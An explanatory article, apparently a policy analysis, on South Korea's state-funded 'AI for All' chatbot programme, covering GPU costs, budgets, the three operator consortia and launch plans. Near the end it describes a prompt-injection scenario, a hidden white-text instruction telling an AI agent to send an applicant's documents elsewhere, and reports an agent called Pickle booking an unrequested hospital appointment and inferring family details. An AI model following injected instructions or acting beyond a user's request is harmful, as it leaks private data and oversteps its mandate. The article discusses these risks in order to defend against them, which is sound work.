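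An operator that is not allowed to limit the number of questions can still answer them with a smaller model. SK Telecom has a 7-billion-parameter model that needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Llama 3.3. But Nam points out that small models may struggle with complex questions and with public services, the part of the programme that is supposed to distinguish it from ChatGPT.

### Why a model with 519 billion parameters can be cheap to run

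Nam also warned that some Korean models have more than 500 billion parameters, so each GPU might serve far fewer people. If the computing work rose in proportion to a model's size, using SK Telecom's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, would cut the number of daily users served from 18.4 million to about 2.5 million.

But A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.3 uses all 70 billion. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations for every active parameter, so A.X K1 needs about 66 billion operations per token and Llama 3.3 about 140 billion. If arithmetic were the only limit, the Korean model, though much larger, could serve about 39 million people a day.

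The inactive parameters still take up memory, which offsets part of this gain. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.3 fits on one B200 and leaves about 110 gigabytes for conversations in progress. A.X K1 would nearly fill three B200s, so an operator would probably spread it across more than three and lose some time exchanging data between them.

The GPUs also have to read the parameters from memory, and how much they read per person depends on the number of simultaneous users. Llama 3.3 reads the same 70 gigabytes whether it serves one person or 100, so each person's share shrinks as users are added. A mixture-of-experts model reads little for one person, but different tokens need different experts. SK Telecom's newer A.X K2 picks eight of 256 experts for each token, so 100 tokens processed together would need about 96% of the experts if the choices were evenly spread. Such a model needs many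 users at once for its low number of active parameters to save money. A popular national chatbot should have that many for most of the day, and could plausibly end up near Nam's original figure.

### The ministry's more cautious figure

Kong Jin-ho of the ministry said on 1 September that the roughly 2,000 B200s in the 2027 budget could serve around 10 million people a day. He called the money sufficient, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. By Nam's method, 2,000 GPUs could serve 144 million people a day, nearly three times the population.

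| Assumption | Daily users per GPU | With 256 GPUs | With 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's estimate | 72,000 | 18.4 million | 9.2 million |
| Ten times as many tokens per user | 7,200 | 1.8 million | 0.9 million |
| Work in proportion to A.X K1's total parameters | 9,700 | 2.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Work in proportion to A.X K1's active parameters | 153,000 | 39 million | 20 million |
| Kong's figure for 2027 | 5,000 | 1.3 million | 0.6 million |

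If GPU speed and peak demand are the same as in Nam's estimate, Kong's figure allows each user almost 29,000 tokens a day, or 58 answers of 500 tokens. The ministry may instead expect slower models or want plenty of spare capacity. Kong's figure is fairly close to the one for agent-heavy use, so it is the better guide for 2027, but it is probably too high for a simple chatbot in December.

Each operator is aiming for about 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026. If a fifth of those users came on the same day, an operator with 128 GPUs would have to serve a million people. That is well within its capacity by Nam's estimate but well beyond it by Kong's. KT says it is preparing its system for up to 20 million users, which suggests that it expects light use or is counting on its own hardware.

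According to 안, ministry official Lee Jong-geun said in July that 512 GPUs were more or less enough to develop a chatbot and connect some public services to it, and that the ministry had consulted companies beforehand. He was talking about development, so it remains unclear whether 512 GPUs can handle public use. They may not have to for long, because the 2027 budget year begins 17 days after the planned launch, but renting and installing another 1,500 GPUs could take longer.

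The government may have other GPUs it could use if the chatbot is overloaded. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* cites industry sources who say 51.8% of the 10,104 GPUs were in use in September. That left almost 4,900 idle, more than nine times as many as the three operators received in total. The government has allocated them to 215 other projects, so lending some to the chatbot would take negotiation.

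### What the 250 billion won would buy

The 170 billion won ($120 million) for GPUs would cover renting the 2,000 B200s at roughly 7.1 million won a month each, slightly more than the ministry's 6.6 million won valuation of the 2026 GPUs. The rest of the money is 50 billion won for agents and 30 billion won in direct support for the three consortia, which they can also spend on running their systems and keeping them stable.

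The operators probably won't get equal shares of the GPU money. Kim Kyung-man expects to know by about March which services people use most, and said the ministry would be likely to distribute the money according to actual use. An operator with more members, and more active ones, could get more. This is sensible, since a busy service needs more GPUs. It would also correct the imbalance from the tender, in which nearly equal bids received very unequal support.

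But the total stays the same however much people use the services. If all three doubled their traffic, each would still receive the same amount and have to pay for the extra answers itself. If the ministry measures use in tokens, it will also reward long-winded answers.

The government classed the 250 billion won as part of the "citizen participation budget", a category for projects in which the public has a say. 손 (2026), in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*, reports that this budget rose from 13.7 billion won to a record 301 billion. AI for All accounts for 83% of it, and the other 20 projects share 51 billion won. The increase therefore reflects one programme, which began as a presidential campaign pledge, much more than any general growth in citizens' control over spending.

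### What the National Assembly passed

The Assembly approved the 2027 national budget of 825 trillion won on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). Lawmakers raised the ministry's budget by 81.5 billion won to 29.7 trillion won (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*).

That account and 연 (2026), *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자*, both list AI for All among the priorities, but neither gives a separate amount for it. 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reports that the ministry's total for AI stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, so the 250 billion won probably survived. However, the government had proposed 9.42 trillion won, and a total rounded to 9.4 trillion could hide a cut of about 70 billion. Lawmakers could also have moved money between programmes.

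Even if fully funded, AI for All would take up less than 3% of the ministry's AI spending. The September proposal set aside fifteen times as much, 3.85 trillion won, for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation GPUs, mainly to train a Korean model that can compete with the world's best.

### The cost per user

If each operator reaches its target of 5 million monthly users and keeps them through 2027, the three services will have 15 million users in total. The 250 billion won would come to about 16,700 won ($12) per user for the year. With 10 million users each, or 30 million in total, it would be about 8,300 won ($6). The cost per person would be somewhat higher because someone who uses two of the services counts as two users.

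According to the Incross survey, Koreans who pay for AI spend an average of 36,000 won a month, or 432,000 won a year. AI for All would cost the state about 2% to 4% of that per user.

The comparison makes AI for All look better than it should. The 250 billion won excludes the money the operators must contribute themselves and their spending on developing models. A subscription price has to cover such costs, and subscribers also use AI more than most people do. Any company, including OpenAI, spends little on someone who opens a free chatbot twice a month.

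Counting only the GPUs, the cost per user depends heavily on the type of use. At the 2027 rental price, Nam's typical user would cost about 1,200 won a year, while Kong's figure of 5,000 users per GPU gives 17,000 won. Someone who kept a chatbot writing day and night would cost about 425,000 won, almost exactly what the average subscriber pays. The state could easily afford to serve everyone who wants an occasional answer. Unlimited use is expensive because of a small number of heavy users and, from 2027, the agents.

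### How the operators could make money

The operators could charge for extras or show advertising with them, and they could also earn money through their partners. 최 and 윤 report that KT plans to connect its service with the price-comparison site Danawa, the fashion retailer Musinsa and the property app Zigbang. Kakao wants people to shop, book and pay inside its messaging app, and plans a marketplace for agents from outside developers. Either company could take a commission on what people buy.

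Replacing the state's 250 billion won a year with subscriptions alone would take about 580,000 people paying 36,000 won a month. That is only 2% of 30 million users, but nearly a third of the 1.8 million Koreans who were paying for any AI service, according to the bidding documents. The real number would have to be higher, since subscribers would also use more computing power.

Commissions might be more promising for companies that already run shops and payment systems. To raise the same amount at a rate of 3%, for example, the operators would have to arrange sales of 8.3 trillion won a year, or about 280,000 won for each of 30 million users. But commissions would give operators a reason to have the chatbot recommend a partner's product over a cheaper one. People may trust AI for All more than an ordinary shopping app because the government backs it, so the ministry should at least make operators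 label paid recommendations.

SK Telecom also plans to sell computing power. On 9 November it signed an agreement with Nvidia and Rebellions to combine their chips in its data centres and sell tokens to companies and public bodies, according to 안, 박 and 권 (2026), in *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*. This is a separate business, but it could help pay for a free chatbot. If peak demand is six times the average, five sixths of a chatbot's computing capacity is idle when demand is average, and SK Telecom could sell some of the idle capacity on its own machines to other customers.

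An operator might also accept a loss because a free assistant could keep people loyal to its phone network or messaging app and, if users consent, their conversations could help improve its models. These benefits are hard to value, so it is hard to predict how long a company would keep accepting the loss.

### When the support ends

Like most online services, AI for All will become cheaper per user as it grows, up to a point. But every answer takes computing power, so the most popular operator will face the largest bill when the state withdraws. 최 and 윤 list finding a business model that keeps the service free after that as one of the programme's unsolved problems. In July, Nam had quoted an AI company official who thought the December timetable was feasible but did not see how token costs would be covered.

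Four years of support at the 2027 level, through 2030, would cost 1 trillion won (about $700 million), or less if the government reduces its share as planned. By then, better chips and more efficient models will probably have made each token much cheaper, but agents may use up the savings by generating more tokens. An operator that doesn't earn enough from its extras could move its better features to a paid version, switch to a smaller model, or close the service.

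Some critics would spend the money differently. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government could crowd out private companies if it developed chatbots for the public itself. He wants public bodies to buy commercial Korean AI services instead, so that start-ups gain a sales record they can show to other customers. Companies build and own the services under AI for All, so the plan differs somewhat from what Ko fears. But a start-up that wants to charge for a chatbot must still compete with free ones, and the GPU subsidy doesn't give it a sales record.

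Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, would judge the government's AI budget by how many companies grow and how much economic value they create, rather than by the amount spent. The ministry could apply both ideas to AI for All by paying operators for each benefit application that an agent completes correctly. A small developer with a good agent could then compete for the money without having millions of users.

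President Lee's coupons would also let users decide which companies receive public money. But unless the coupons were very small, they would cost far more than the current plan. A coupon of 5,000 won a month, a seventh of what paying users now spend, would cost 3.1 trillion won a year for 52 million people, more than twelve times the 2027 budget for AI for All. That budget would cover about 400 won a month per person.

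## The three consortia and the services they plan

SK Telecom, KT, Kakao, ESTsoft, Genon and MKD each led a bid to offer free AI on these terms, as 서 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*. Kakao is a messenger company, but its consortium includes LG Uplus, the country's third mobile carrier, so all three carriers took part in the tender.

ESTsoft, which makes antivirus software and other programs for the general public, bid with seven partners, while Genon and MKD bid alone. According to *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은* (남, 2026), Genon had opened a public portal for AI agents in May and said it could quickly turn this into an AI for All service. MKD sells organisations a system that answers questions from their internal documents, which is much further from a national chatbot than Genon's portal.

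### How three bidders won

MKD was eliminated in the document review, and the ministry told the bidders the results on 21 August. The other five bidders gave presentations on 27 August. The ministry named SK Telecom, KT and Kakao as the winners the next morning.

Money Today's *A 'Everyone's AI' that everyone can use as easily as Hangul* lists the points for each criterion. In the document review, bidders could earn up to 40 points for their models and service, 30 for their GPU and infrastructure plans, and 30 for their plan to develop the service. In the presentation, they could earn up to 50 points for convenience and for attracting and keeping users, 30 for quality and safety, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry.

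A strong plan for attracting users could therefore make up for a weak one on safety, since a bidder with half marks for quality and safety would lose only 15 points out of 100. The models may have counted only in the document review, which Han (2026), in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of “AI for Everyone”*, describes as a test of eligibility. ESTsoft and Genon could hardly compete with a telephone company, or with Kakao and its messaging app KakaoTalk, for the 50 points that depended partly on attracting users.

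Bidders could also earn up to three extra points by contributing more of their own money. The winners' scores were so close that this bonus may have decided which of them received the most GPUs.

The ministry withheld the scores at the bidders' request. At the kick-off event on 4 September, ministry official Kim Kyung-man also questioned whether it would be right to publish the losers' scores. That is a reasonable concern for a small company like Genon, but the ministry could have published only the winners' scores.

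Kim (2026) reports that SK Telecom's consortium "ranked first in the second evaluation". The article is about SK Telecom, despite its title, *KTCorporation Selected as “AI for Everyone” Provider*. The ministry has not confirmed the ranking. The phrase may refer to the foundation model contest, because SK Telecom had just come first in that contest's second round.

### Why Naver did not bid

Many people expected Naver, which had its own models and a huge audience, to bid. The company said it had considered the project but preferred to concentrate on its existing AI businesses. It was reportedly worried about the tight schedule and the rule that operators must use other companies' models (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Naver already offers free AI on its own platforms, where it does not have to promote a competitor's model.

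Nam suggests that Naver was also protecting its reputation. After Naver was eliminated from the foundation model contest, another failure could have increased doubts about its AI. Yun (2026), in *The Stage Is Set for a Showdown Between ICT Giants*, quotes an industry insider who thought Naver had little to gain from a government-led platform. These explanations are second-hand, but the insider's is convincing, because Naver would have had to spend its own money on a second free chatbot that might have drawn people away from its existing services.

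Naver's absence makes the operators' task harder. They have to compete with Naver's free AI as well as ChatGPT and Gemini, and they cannot put a button for their own services on Naver's search page, which many Koreans open first.

### SK Telecom's phone calls

SK Telecom named its service 에이닷올, roughly "A-dot All", after its existing A. assistant. People should be able to use it by phone call, text message, app or website.

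The AI can also make calls itself. At a seminar on 14 October, Yoon Hyun-sang, who heads planning for A., described how it books a restaurant, as 김 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*. The user asks for a table and chooses from the restaurants the AI finds. The AI then calls the restaurant from the user's own number, says it is an AI agent acting for them, and agrees a time and the number of guests. It can also ask about parking, a private room or bringing a dog.

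Yoon said SK Telecom could connect to the booking companies' software instead, but that this would limit the AI to what their systems support. A phone call also works with a restaurant that has never joined a booking site. But someone at the restaurant has to answer, and if a user asks the AI to check five restaurants before choosing one, the other four will have spent time on a call without getting a booking.

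SK Telecom wants to use the same method to call shops and government offices that have no software interface. An AI could easily ask an office when it opens or which documents to bring. Applying for a benefit by phone would be much harder, because the office has to know who is applying when the caller is a machine.

The company therefore plans to use direct connections for official documents. Users should be able to obtain 83 kinds of certificate, including proof of registered address, through Government24 and PASS, an identity-checking app, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. Kim reports that users will have to give final approval before the AI acts for them.

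SK Telecom's consortium has 20 members, including SK Telecom itself, and another 11 companies have signed cooperation agreements. Many of the members provide a service that the AI can use. For example, a user who needs a medical appointment describes the symptoms, and the AI suggests nearby hospitals. Goodoc, a health app, can supply the number of people waiting, and the navigation company Tmap Mobility can give directions. Shinhan Card and Hana Card can handle payments, and Liner can provide AI search.

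SK Telecom calls itself the "AI orchestrator" of this group. Its system identifies what the user needs, then chooses a model and connects it to a partner's service, according to Financial News' *SK Telecom Co., Ltd. (SKT) Partners with Finance, Education, and Healthcare Companies* (2026). The main model is SK Telecom's own A.X K2, and the system will also use models from Upstage, Motif and LG.

The company is also developing an agent that makes suggestions without being asked. A job seeker could give it a CV and a vacancy that interests them, and it would report similar openings and suggest other suitable kinds of work. It would organise a small shop owner's sales and tax records and look for government support.

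As of mid-October, SK Telecom was still developing the phone calls and was examining problems with identity checks, security and payments. Yoon said the company was following the big foreign firms and preferred to launch quickly and improve the service as customers responded. This approach is sensible for a chatbot but riskier for an AI that calls strangers from a customer's number, because the customer may have to deal with the restaurant if the AI books the wrong evening.

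### KT's button on other companies' sites

KT has named its service 이음큐브 ("Ieum Cube"), from a Korean word for joining things. It will have a separate app and website, but KT's main idea is "Ieum Inside", which puts the AI into services people already use.

KT has demonstrated this on Danawa, the price-comparison site. Someone looking for a window air conditioner presses a button on the page and describes the room and what they want. The AI recommends models that would fit and compares their prices, power consumption and main features. The user can then buy one without leaving the site, as 서 (2026) explains in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용*.

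When recommending an air conditioner, KT's AI starts from the products on sale, whereas someone using a general chatbot has to check afterwards whether a shop sells the recommended model at the price given. The property app Zigbang could use the same approach to find flats that match what a user has said in earlier conversations. Companies outside the consortium can apply for a software kit that adds the button to their own sites, and five to seven had asked to join by September.

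KT's consortium has 17 members. Besides Upstage, Motif and Zigbang, they include the fashion retailer Musinsa, the educational broadcaster EBS, BC Card and the chip designer Rebellions, according to Telecompaper's *KT consortium plans December launch for integrated AI service* (2026). NC AI is also a member, so KT has recruited two of the three teams the ministry eliminated from the foundation model contest.

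Reports differ on which model KT's service will use most. Nam names KT's own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, but KT executive Lee Jin-hyung said in September that the service would mostly use Upstage's Solar. Lee's account is probably more reliable, since he also explained what the other models would do. Motif's model would handle very long texts, NC AI's would produce 3D images and sound, KT's would work with mixed text and images, and Saltlux's would specialise in public services.

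People will first log in to the KT-led service with an account from Daum, which Upstage was buying in August. If the purchase goes through, Upstage will control both the service's main model and its accounts.

KT's AI is to tell people which benefits suit their situation and, where the government has opened the necessary connection, help them apply. Elsewhere it will have to send them to a government app. At first, KT plans only to explain how to complete forms, without entering people's identifying details, according to 안 (2026), in *여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥 [종합]*. This is safer, but people who struggle with forms will still have to do most of the work themselves.

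In KT's travel example, a user asks for a trip, and the AI finds suitable accommodation, leads the user to a booking, adds it to a calendar and sends a reminder. Lee Kyung-nam, who runs search at Daum, admitted that the AI could misunderstand someone and book a room they did not want. In October the partners were still discussing who should have authority over the last step.

If use rises sharply, KT plans to draw on about 20% spare capacity and then add GPUs of its own. Lee Jin-hyung did not rule out slowing the service down if demand went beyond that. This would not necessarily break the promise of unlimited use, but it could feel much like a usage limit to users at peak times.

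### Kakao's assistant and its marketplace

Kakao can reach the public most easily, because KakaoTalk has about 48 million users and South Korea has 52 million people. Its service, 톡톡박사 (roughly "Dr. Talk-Talk"), lets people talk to a character called Boksim-i. They can open it from their list of friends or chats without installing another app. The interface runs on the web, so Kakao could also offer it on computers or through another organisation's site. Vice president Kim Se-woong mentioned Government24 as a possibility.

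The user would deal with one assistant, which would divide the work among several specialised agents. If someone asked for an official document and a clinic appointment, for example, the assistant would send the first request to a public services agent and the second to a health agent. It would then return both results in the same chat, where the user could also pay. Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shin-a, calls this "one person, N agents", an extension of the government's slogan of one AI agent per person.

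Kakao intends to have outside developers build some of these agents. It already runs PlayMCP, a platform where developers can test connections between AI and other services. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Kakao plans to link PlayMCP to a marketplace where users choose agents much as they choose phone apps. It is also preparing checks to stop outside agents from taking personal data without permission.

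Start-ups had some difficulty joining the consortium. Kim said the tender's conditions made it hard to include companies in capital impairment, meaning their losses had used up part of the money shareholders had paid in. Young technology companies often lose money for years, so this rule excluded some of the firms the programme was supposed to help. Kakao created a separate alliance for these start-ups. They can still build agents, but presumably not as full members of the consortium.

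The consortium has 15 members, four of them from LG Group. LG AI Research supplies the EXAONE models, which Kakao will use alongside its own Kanana. LG CNS will connect the service to public systems, and LG Electronics will link it to household appliances. Seoul National University Hospital, Shinhan Bank and the chip designer FuriosaAI are also members.

LG Uplus will test the service on a large scale and check its quality, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Carriers Join Forces for "AI for Everyone" Project*. LG Uplus also plans to release a "lite" version of a telephone AI by the end of the year, so SK Telecom will not be the only operator with a voice service. Kakao also has some experience with public services, since it developed an AI assistant with the interior ministry before the tender.

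### Different partners, similar models

| | SK Telecom | KT | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, including the leader | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| Main models | A.X K2, Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Solar Pro 4, Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, Motif 3 | Kanana, EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| Ways in | App, website, phone calls, texts | App, website, Daum, partners' sites, television | KakaoTalk, website, LG Uplus's telephone AI |
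| Monthly users by end of 2026 | 5 million | About 5 million | 5 million |
| Plan for 2027 | 10 million users | Capacity for up to 20 million | 10 million users |

The consortia overlap a good deal. SK Telecom uses Solar and Motif 3, whose developers belong to KT's consortium, and K-EXAONE, whose developer, LG, works with Kakao. Such overlap is likely because operators must use other Korean companies' models. The three chatbots may therefore answer ordinary questions about equally well. They differ more in how people reach the AI and what it can do for them.

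SK Telecom depends least on partners for bookings because its service can call any restaurant with a telephone. Its certificate and medical services still need the government's systems and other companies' data. Kakao controls how users reach its service but needs outside developers to make its marketplace worth visiting. KT depends most on other companies. If Danawa or Zigbang lost interest or chose a competitor's AI, KT would lose the function that partner provides and part of its audience.

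SK Telecom's phone line looks like the best design for people who have never used AI, because an 80-year-old can make a call without installing anything or learning what a prompt is. However, it is hard to compare five benefits by ear or notice a wrong digit in an account number. The service would also help far fewer people if it worked only for SK Telecom's customers, who have about 22.5 million mobile lines.

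Kakao will probably introduce AI to more people because they already open KakaoTalk every day. Many older Koreans use it to write to their families, so messaging Boksim-i should feel familiar, but they still have to think of something to ask. KT's button helps with that, because someone looking at air conditioners has an obvious question. The people who struggle most with technology probably don't compare prices on Danawa, so KT's television service could matter more for them. KT's chief executive, Park Yoon-young, has also promised in-person visits, an offline "last mile" that might help more than any of the software.

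### Five million users in 17 days

All three operators gave user figures at the September event. Kakao wants to reach 30 million monthly users by 2030, according to Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026). Lee Jin-hyung said KT did not want to attract users too aggressively. Its figure of 20 million is the number the system should be able to handle, not a target.

With a launch on 15 December, each operator has 17 days to reach 5 million users by the end of the year, which means attracting almost 300,000 new people a day. Kakao could reach its target just from people trying the service out of curiosity, because 5 million is just over a tenth of KakaoTalk's users and anyone who uses the service once in December counts for the whole month. The January and February figures will be a much better measure of whether people find the service useful.

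SK Telecom has a harder task. Yun says its existing assistant, A., has 10 million monthly users, while Mobile Index counted about 1.07 million for the app in October. The larger figure may include people who use A. through the company's other services. If Mobile Index's figure is closer to the number of people who deliberately open an AI assistant, the new service needs almost five times as many users as A. has gained in several years.

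KT's reach is the most difficult to judge. 서 wrote in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색* (2026) that KT's consortium has more than 60 million points of contact with customers. That is more than the population, so many people must be counted more than once. Daum has 48 million accounts, but some may belong to people who have not logged in for years. KT also plans to build AI into Daum's search. If it counts everyone who sees an AI answer there as a user of AI for All, it could reach 5 million users without many people choosing the service.

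### One brand and three accounts

Bae said in September that the programme would "never encourage competition among the consortia" and that they should create a single brand. Kim Kyung-man wanted them to cooperate but also to compete on quality. The ministry plans to distribute GPU funding according to use, which gives them a strong reason to compete. 안 reports that Kim expected people to sign up for each service separately because the three run on different platforms. Kim was considering a shared entrance or marketplace and a public competition to choose a name.

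On 2 December the ministry chose the programme's existing name, 모두의 AI, as the common brand. 김 reports that all three operators had preferred it to the other candidates. Each service will show the common brand next to its own name. 김 does not mention a shared account or entry point.

Someone who wants SK Telecom's AI to phone a restaurant and also wants an agent from Kakao's marketplace will probably need two accounts. They may also have to explain their circumstances twice, since the services have no announced way to share information about users. KT plans to introduce a single login in the first half of 2027, but only for its own service and its partners.

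The common brand should make the programme easier to advertise, and people may trust it more because the government backs it. But one operator's mistakes can also damage the other two. If an agent books the wrong hotel or reveals someone's medical history, many people will blame AI for All, whichever company ran the agent. Showing both names at least lets them see where to complain.

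## From closed beta to the 15 December launch date

Few people outside the programme seem to have tried AI for All. The betas planned for late September began on 16 October, and 유 reports that the first testers came from the consortium companies and public institutions. On 1 December the test was still open only to people connected with the services, according to 송.

Such testers can find crashes and slow answers, but they are less likely to show how a 75-year-old who has never used a chatbot will phrase a question, or whether that person will notice a wrong answer. The tender allowed an operator to open its beta to the whole population, which would have been a better test of both. Instead, most ordinary users will first try the services on or after launch day.

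### What the operators tested

SK Telecom and Kakao planned to start with ordinary chatbots. SK Telecom's included web search, and the company wanted to check answer quality and ease of use, according to 김's *국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선* (2026). Kakao's would suggest questions about welfare benefits or festivals to people who did not know what to ask. Kakao also wanted to see whether people came back after trying it once, 정 reports.

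KT's testers were to ask about the weather, shares, government policies, cars and property, according to *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥* (안, 2026). If someone asked about a benefit, the AI would explain who qualified and link to the official page. KT planned to add more testers and more tasks in November.

The October tests mainly covered answers, although payments and applications can do more harm. KT said it would use the beta to examine the risk of unwanted bookings, but its list for October did not include them.

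The ministry scheduled its first inspection for 16 October, behind closed doors. Public comments on progress have been very general. Lee Geon-su, who runs KT's partner Daum, said on 12 October that the partners had come a long way in very little time (안, 2026, *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*). At the cabinet meeting on 1 December, Bae compared the services' performance with that of foreign paid versions, but 송's account gives no error rate.

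An error rate would be more useful than the comparison. If 5 million people each asked the AI one question about a benefit in a month, a 1% error rate would mean 50,000 wrong answers.

### What opens on 15 December

On 2 December, the day the ministry confirmed the three service names, the companies were still making final checks, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Six days earlier, KT and Kakao had not settled on service names, and Kakao had also applied for a trademark on 닥터톡톡, according to 최 and 윤.

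| | Planned for launch | Planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom (에이닷올) | Chatbot, public-service assistant, some agents that carry out tasks | More specialised agents |
| KT (이음큐브) | Answers to questions, alerts based on earlier conversations, 3D images | Single login for partners' services |
| Kakao (톡톡박사) | Chatbot, basic agent functions | Agents for finance and other fields, agents that users design by describing them |
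| NIPA's plans for all three | Mainly general-purpose chatbots | Train booking, guidance on benefits, links to other public AI projects |

SK Telecom is also preparing to let non-customers call its AI, so older people could keep their current provider.

It is less clear how much of the public-service agent will be ready. The tender required one at launch, but on 26 November NIPA said the December services would concentrate on chatbots, according to 이 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화"*. In 2027, NIPA plans to add booking for the KTX high-speed train and benefit guidance based on public data, if it can get more money. On 1 December, Bae told the cabinet that the services would include agents connected to public services, though the complete version might not be ready until the end of 2027.

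Both statements can be true if the first version connects to only a few government systems. At the end of September, SK Telecom was still discussing such connections with the interior and welfare ministries. On 15 December, users will probably be able to learn about benefits and perhaps obtain some certificates, but they will often have to finish applications on a government site. Delaying the other connections is sensible, given how little testing the agents have had. But the services will then lack much of what should distinguish them from ChatGPT at launch, when the operators most need to attract users.

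The price may still change. 박 reports that on 6 October Bae promised a service with no charge and no usage limit. Eight weeks later, the president objected to making it free. 최 expects officials to discuss a subscription whose fee would be refunded in local currency, which people can spend only in their own area. No such scheme was in place two weeks before the launch.

### One request, from question to payment

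A single request to the kind of agent the programme eventually wants to offer shows the risks most clearly. A 67-year-old with bad knees might ask whether the government will help pay for an operation. A South Korean scheme helps low-income people aged 60 and over pay for knee replacements. Applicants need proof of income status and a doctor's certificate, for which the hospital charges a fee.

The agent first has to tell the person correctly whether they qualify. Someone wrongly told that they qualify loses some time on a failed application, but someone wrongly told that they don't may give up, and nobody will record the mistake. KT's link to the official page lets users check the rules, although the people who most need an agent are the least likely to do so.

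Next, the agent must establish who is asking before it opens any records. Kakao wants to check identity, issue documents and submit them in one continuous process. This is convenient for the applicant, but it also makes it easier for a relative or thief who has the phone and knows its PIN to obtain documents. Identity is even harder to check in phone calls. 이 reports that South Korea's three mobile carriers and Naver limit calls from AI agents to their own customer service centres, partly because of identity checks. SK Telecom is therefore asking restaurants and government offices to take calls from an AI while restricting such calls to its own staff.

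Government data can then fill in the person's address and income, which avoids typing errors. But the agent could select the wrong household member or use an old bank account, and the applicant would unknowingly submit a false form. The agent may also collect more information than the scheme requires. According to 김, members and officials at a National AI Strategy Committee meeting on 6 November said that ministries would need privacy measures as well as data-sharing systems.

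The doctor's certificate involves health information. SK Telecom plans to offer medical information based on people's health records and help them book hospital appointments. KT is building an assistant that remembers conversations and makes suggestions later, and plans to offer its service on television too. If KT does not keep the assistant's memory separate from the television service, a reminder about someone's operation could appear in front of the whole family.

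Finally, the agent has to pay the hospital, and it could pay twice or for the wrong document. SK Telecom is considering asking users for consent again before a booking or payment, and requiring separate authentication for payments.

All these steps carry a more technical risk, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, the agent might look up the certificate fee on a clinic's website where an attacker has hidden an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is for any AI reading the page to send the applicant's documents to another address. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instruction as if the user had written it.

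Developers can train a model to ignore many such instructions, but nobody has a filter that catches all of them. Limiting what the agent can do after it reads an outside page is safer. For example, ordinary software could block every payment to an account not on an approved list, regardless of the model's output. Kakao will need such limits most, because it wants outside developers to supply agents.

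Kakao is considering sending a KakaoTalk notice or text message to people with unfinished applications, telling them how to continue. This could give criminals another way to defraud people. Fake messages with harmful links are already a common form of fraud in South Korea, and a message about a half-finished benefit claim would be easy to imitate. Kakao could reduce this risk by leaving out links and asking people to open the service themselves.

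### The safeguards so far

On 26 November, 19 days before the launch, NIPA's president, Park Yun-kyu, admitted that the agency had not given much weight to problems with agents when it first planned AI for All. He expected the operators to come up with stronger measures on privacy and side effects. Another NIPA official, Moon Jang-won, said the three operators were sharing information on privacy, security and guardrails (rules and filters that restrict an AI's behaviour) and discussing how to manage the risks.

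Pickle, a commercial AI agent that does everyday tasks and had attracted many users in South Korea, had just shown why this was urgent. Two of its mistakes required no attacker. 이 writes that it reportedly phoned a hospital to make an appointment nobody had asked for, and inferred personal details about users' families from the accounts they had connected.

The operators have announced different precautions. Kakao has internal data policies and its own guardrail model, according to *카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스"* (정, 2026). KT plans to keep most identifying details out of forms at first. This is the strongest of these measures, because an AI cannot leak or mistype details it never receives. A guardrail model is harder to judge without knowing how many harmful requests it misses.

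SK Telecom's second request for consent would stop some mistakes, but people who have confirmed many harmless steps tend to confirm the next one without reading it. A good confirmation screen would show the exact amount, the recipient and the documents to be sent, rather than just "Do you agree?", which would mostly protect the company.

The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute, is drafting a guide for companies on what to tell people who use agents. The draft has eight items, according to 안. Companies would have to explain which actions an agent can take, when it needs approval, and which personal data and outside services it uses. They would also have to explain its record of actions, how to stop it, how it makes recommendations, what it cannot do reliably, and how to complain. The guide would be useful for AI for All, but KISDI's Cho Seong-eun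 said in November that it was unlikely to be ready this year, so the services will probably launch first.

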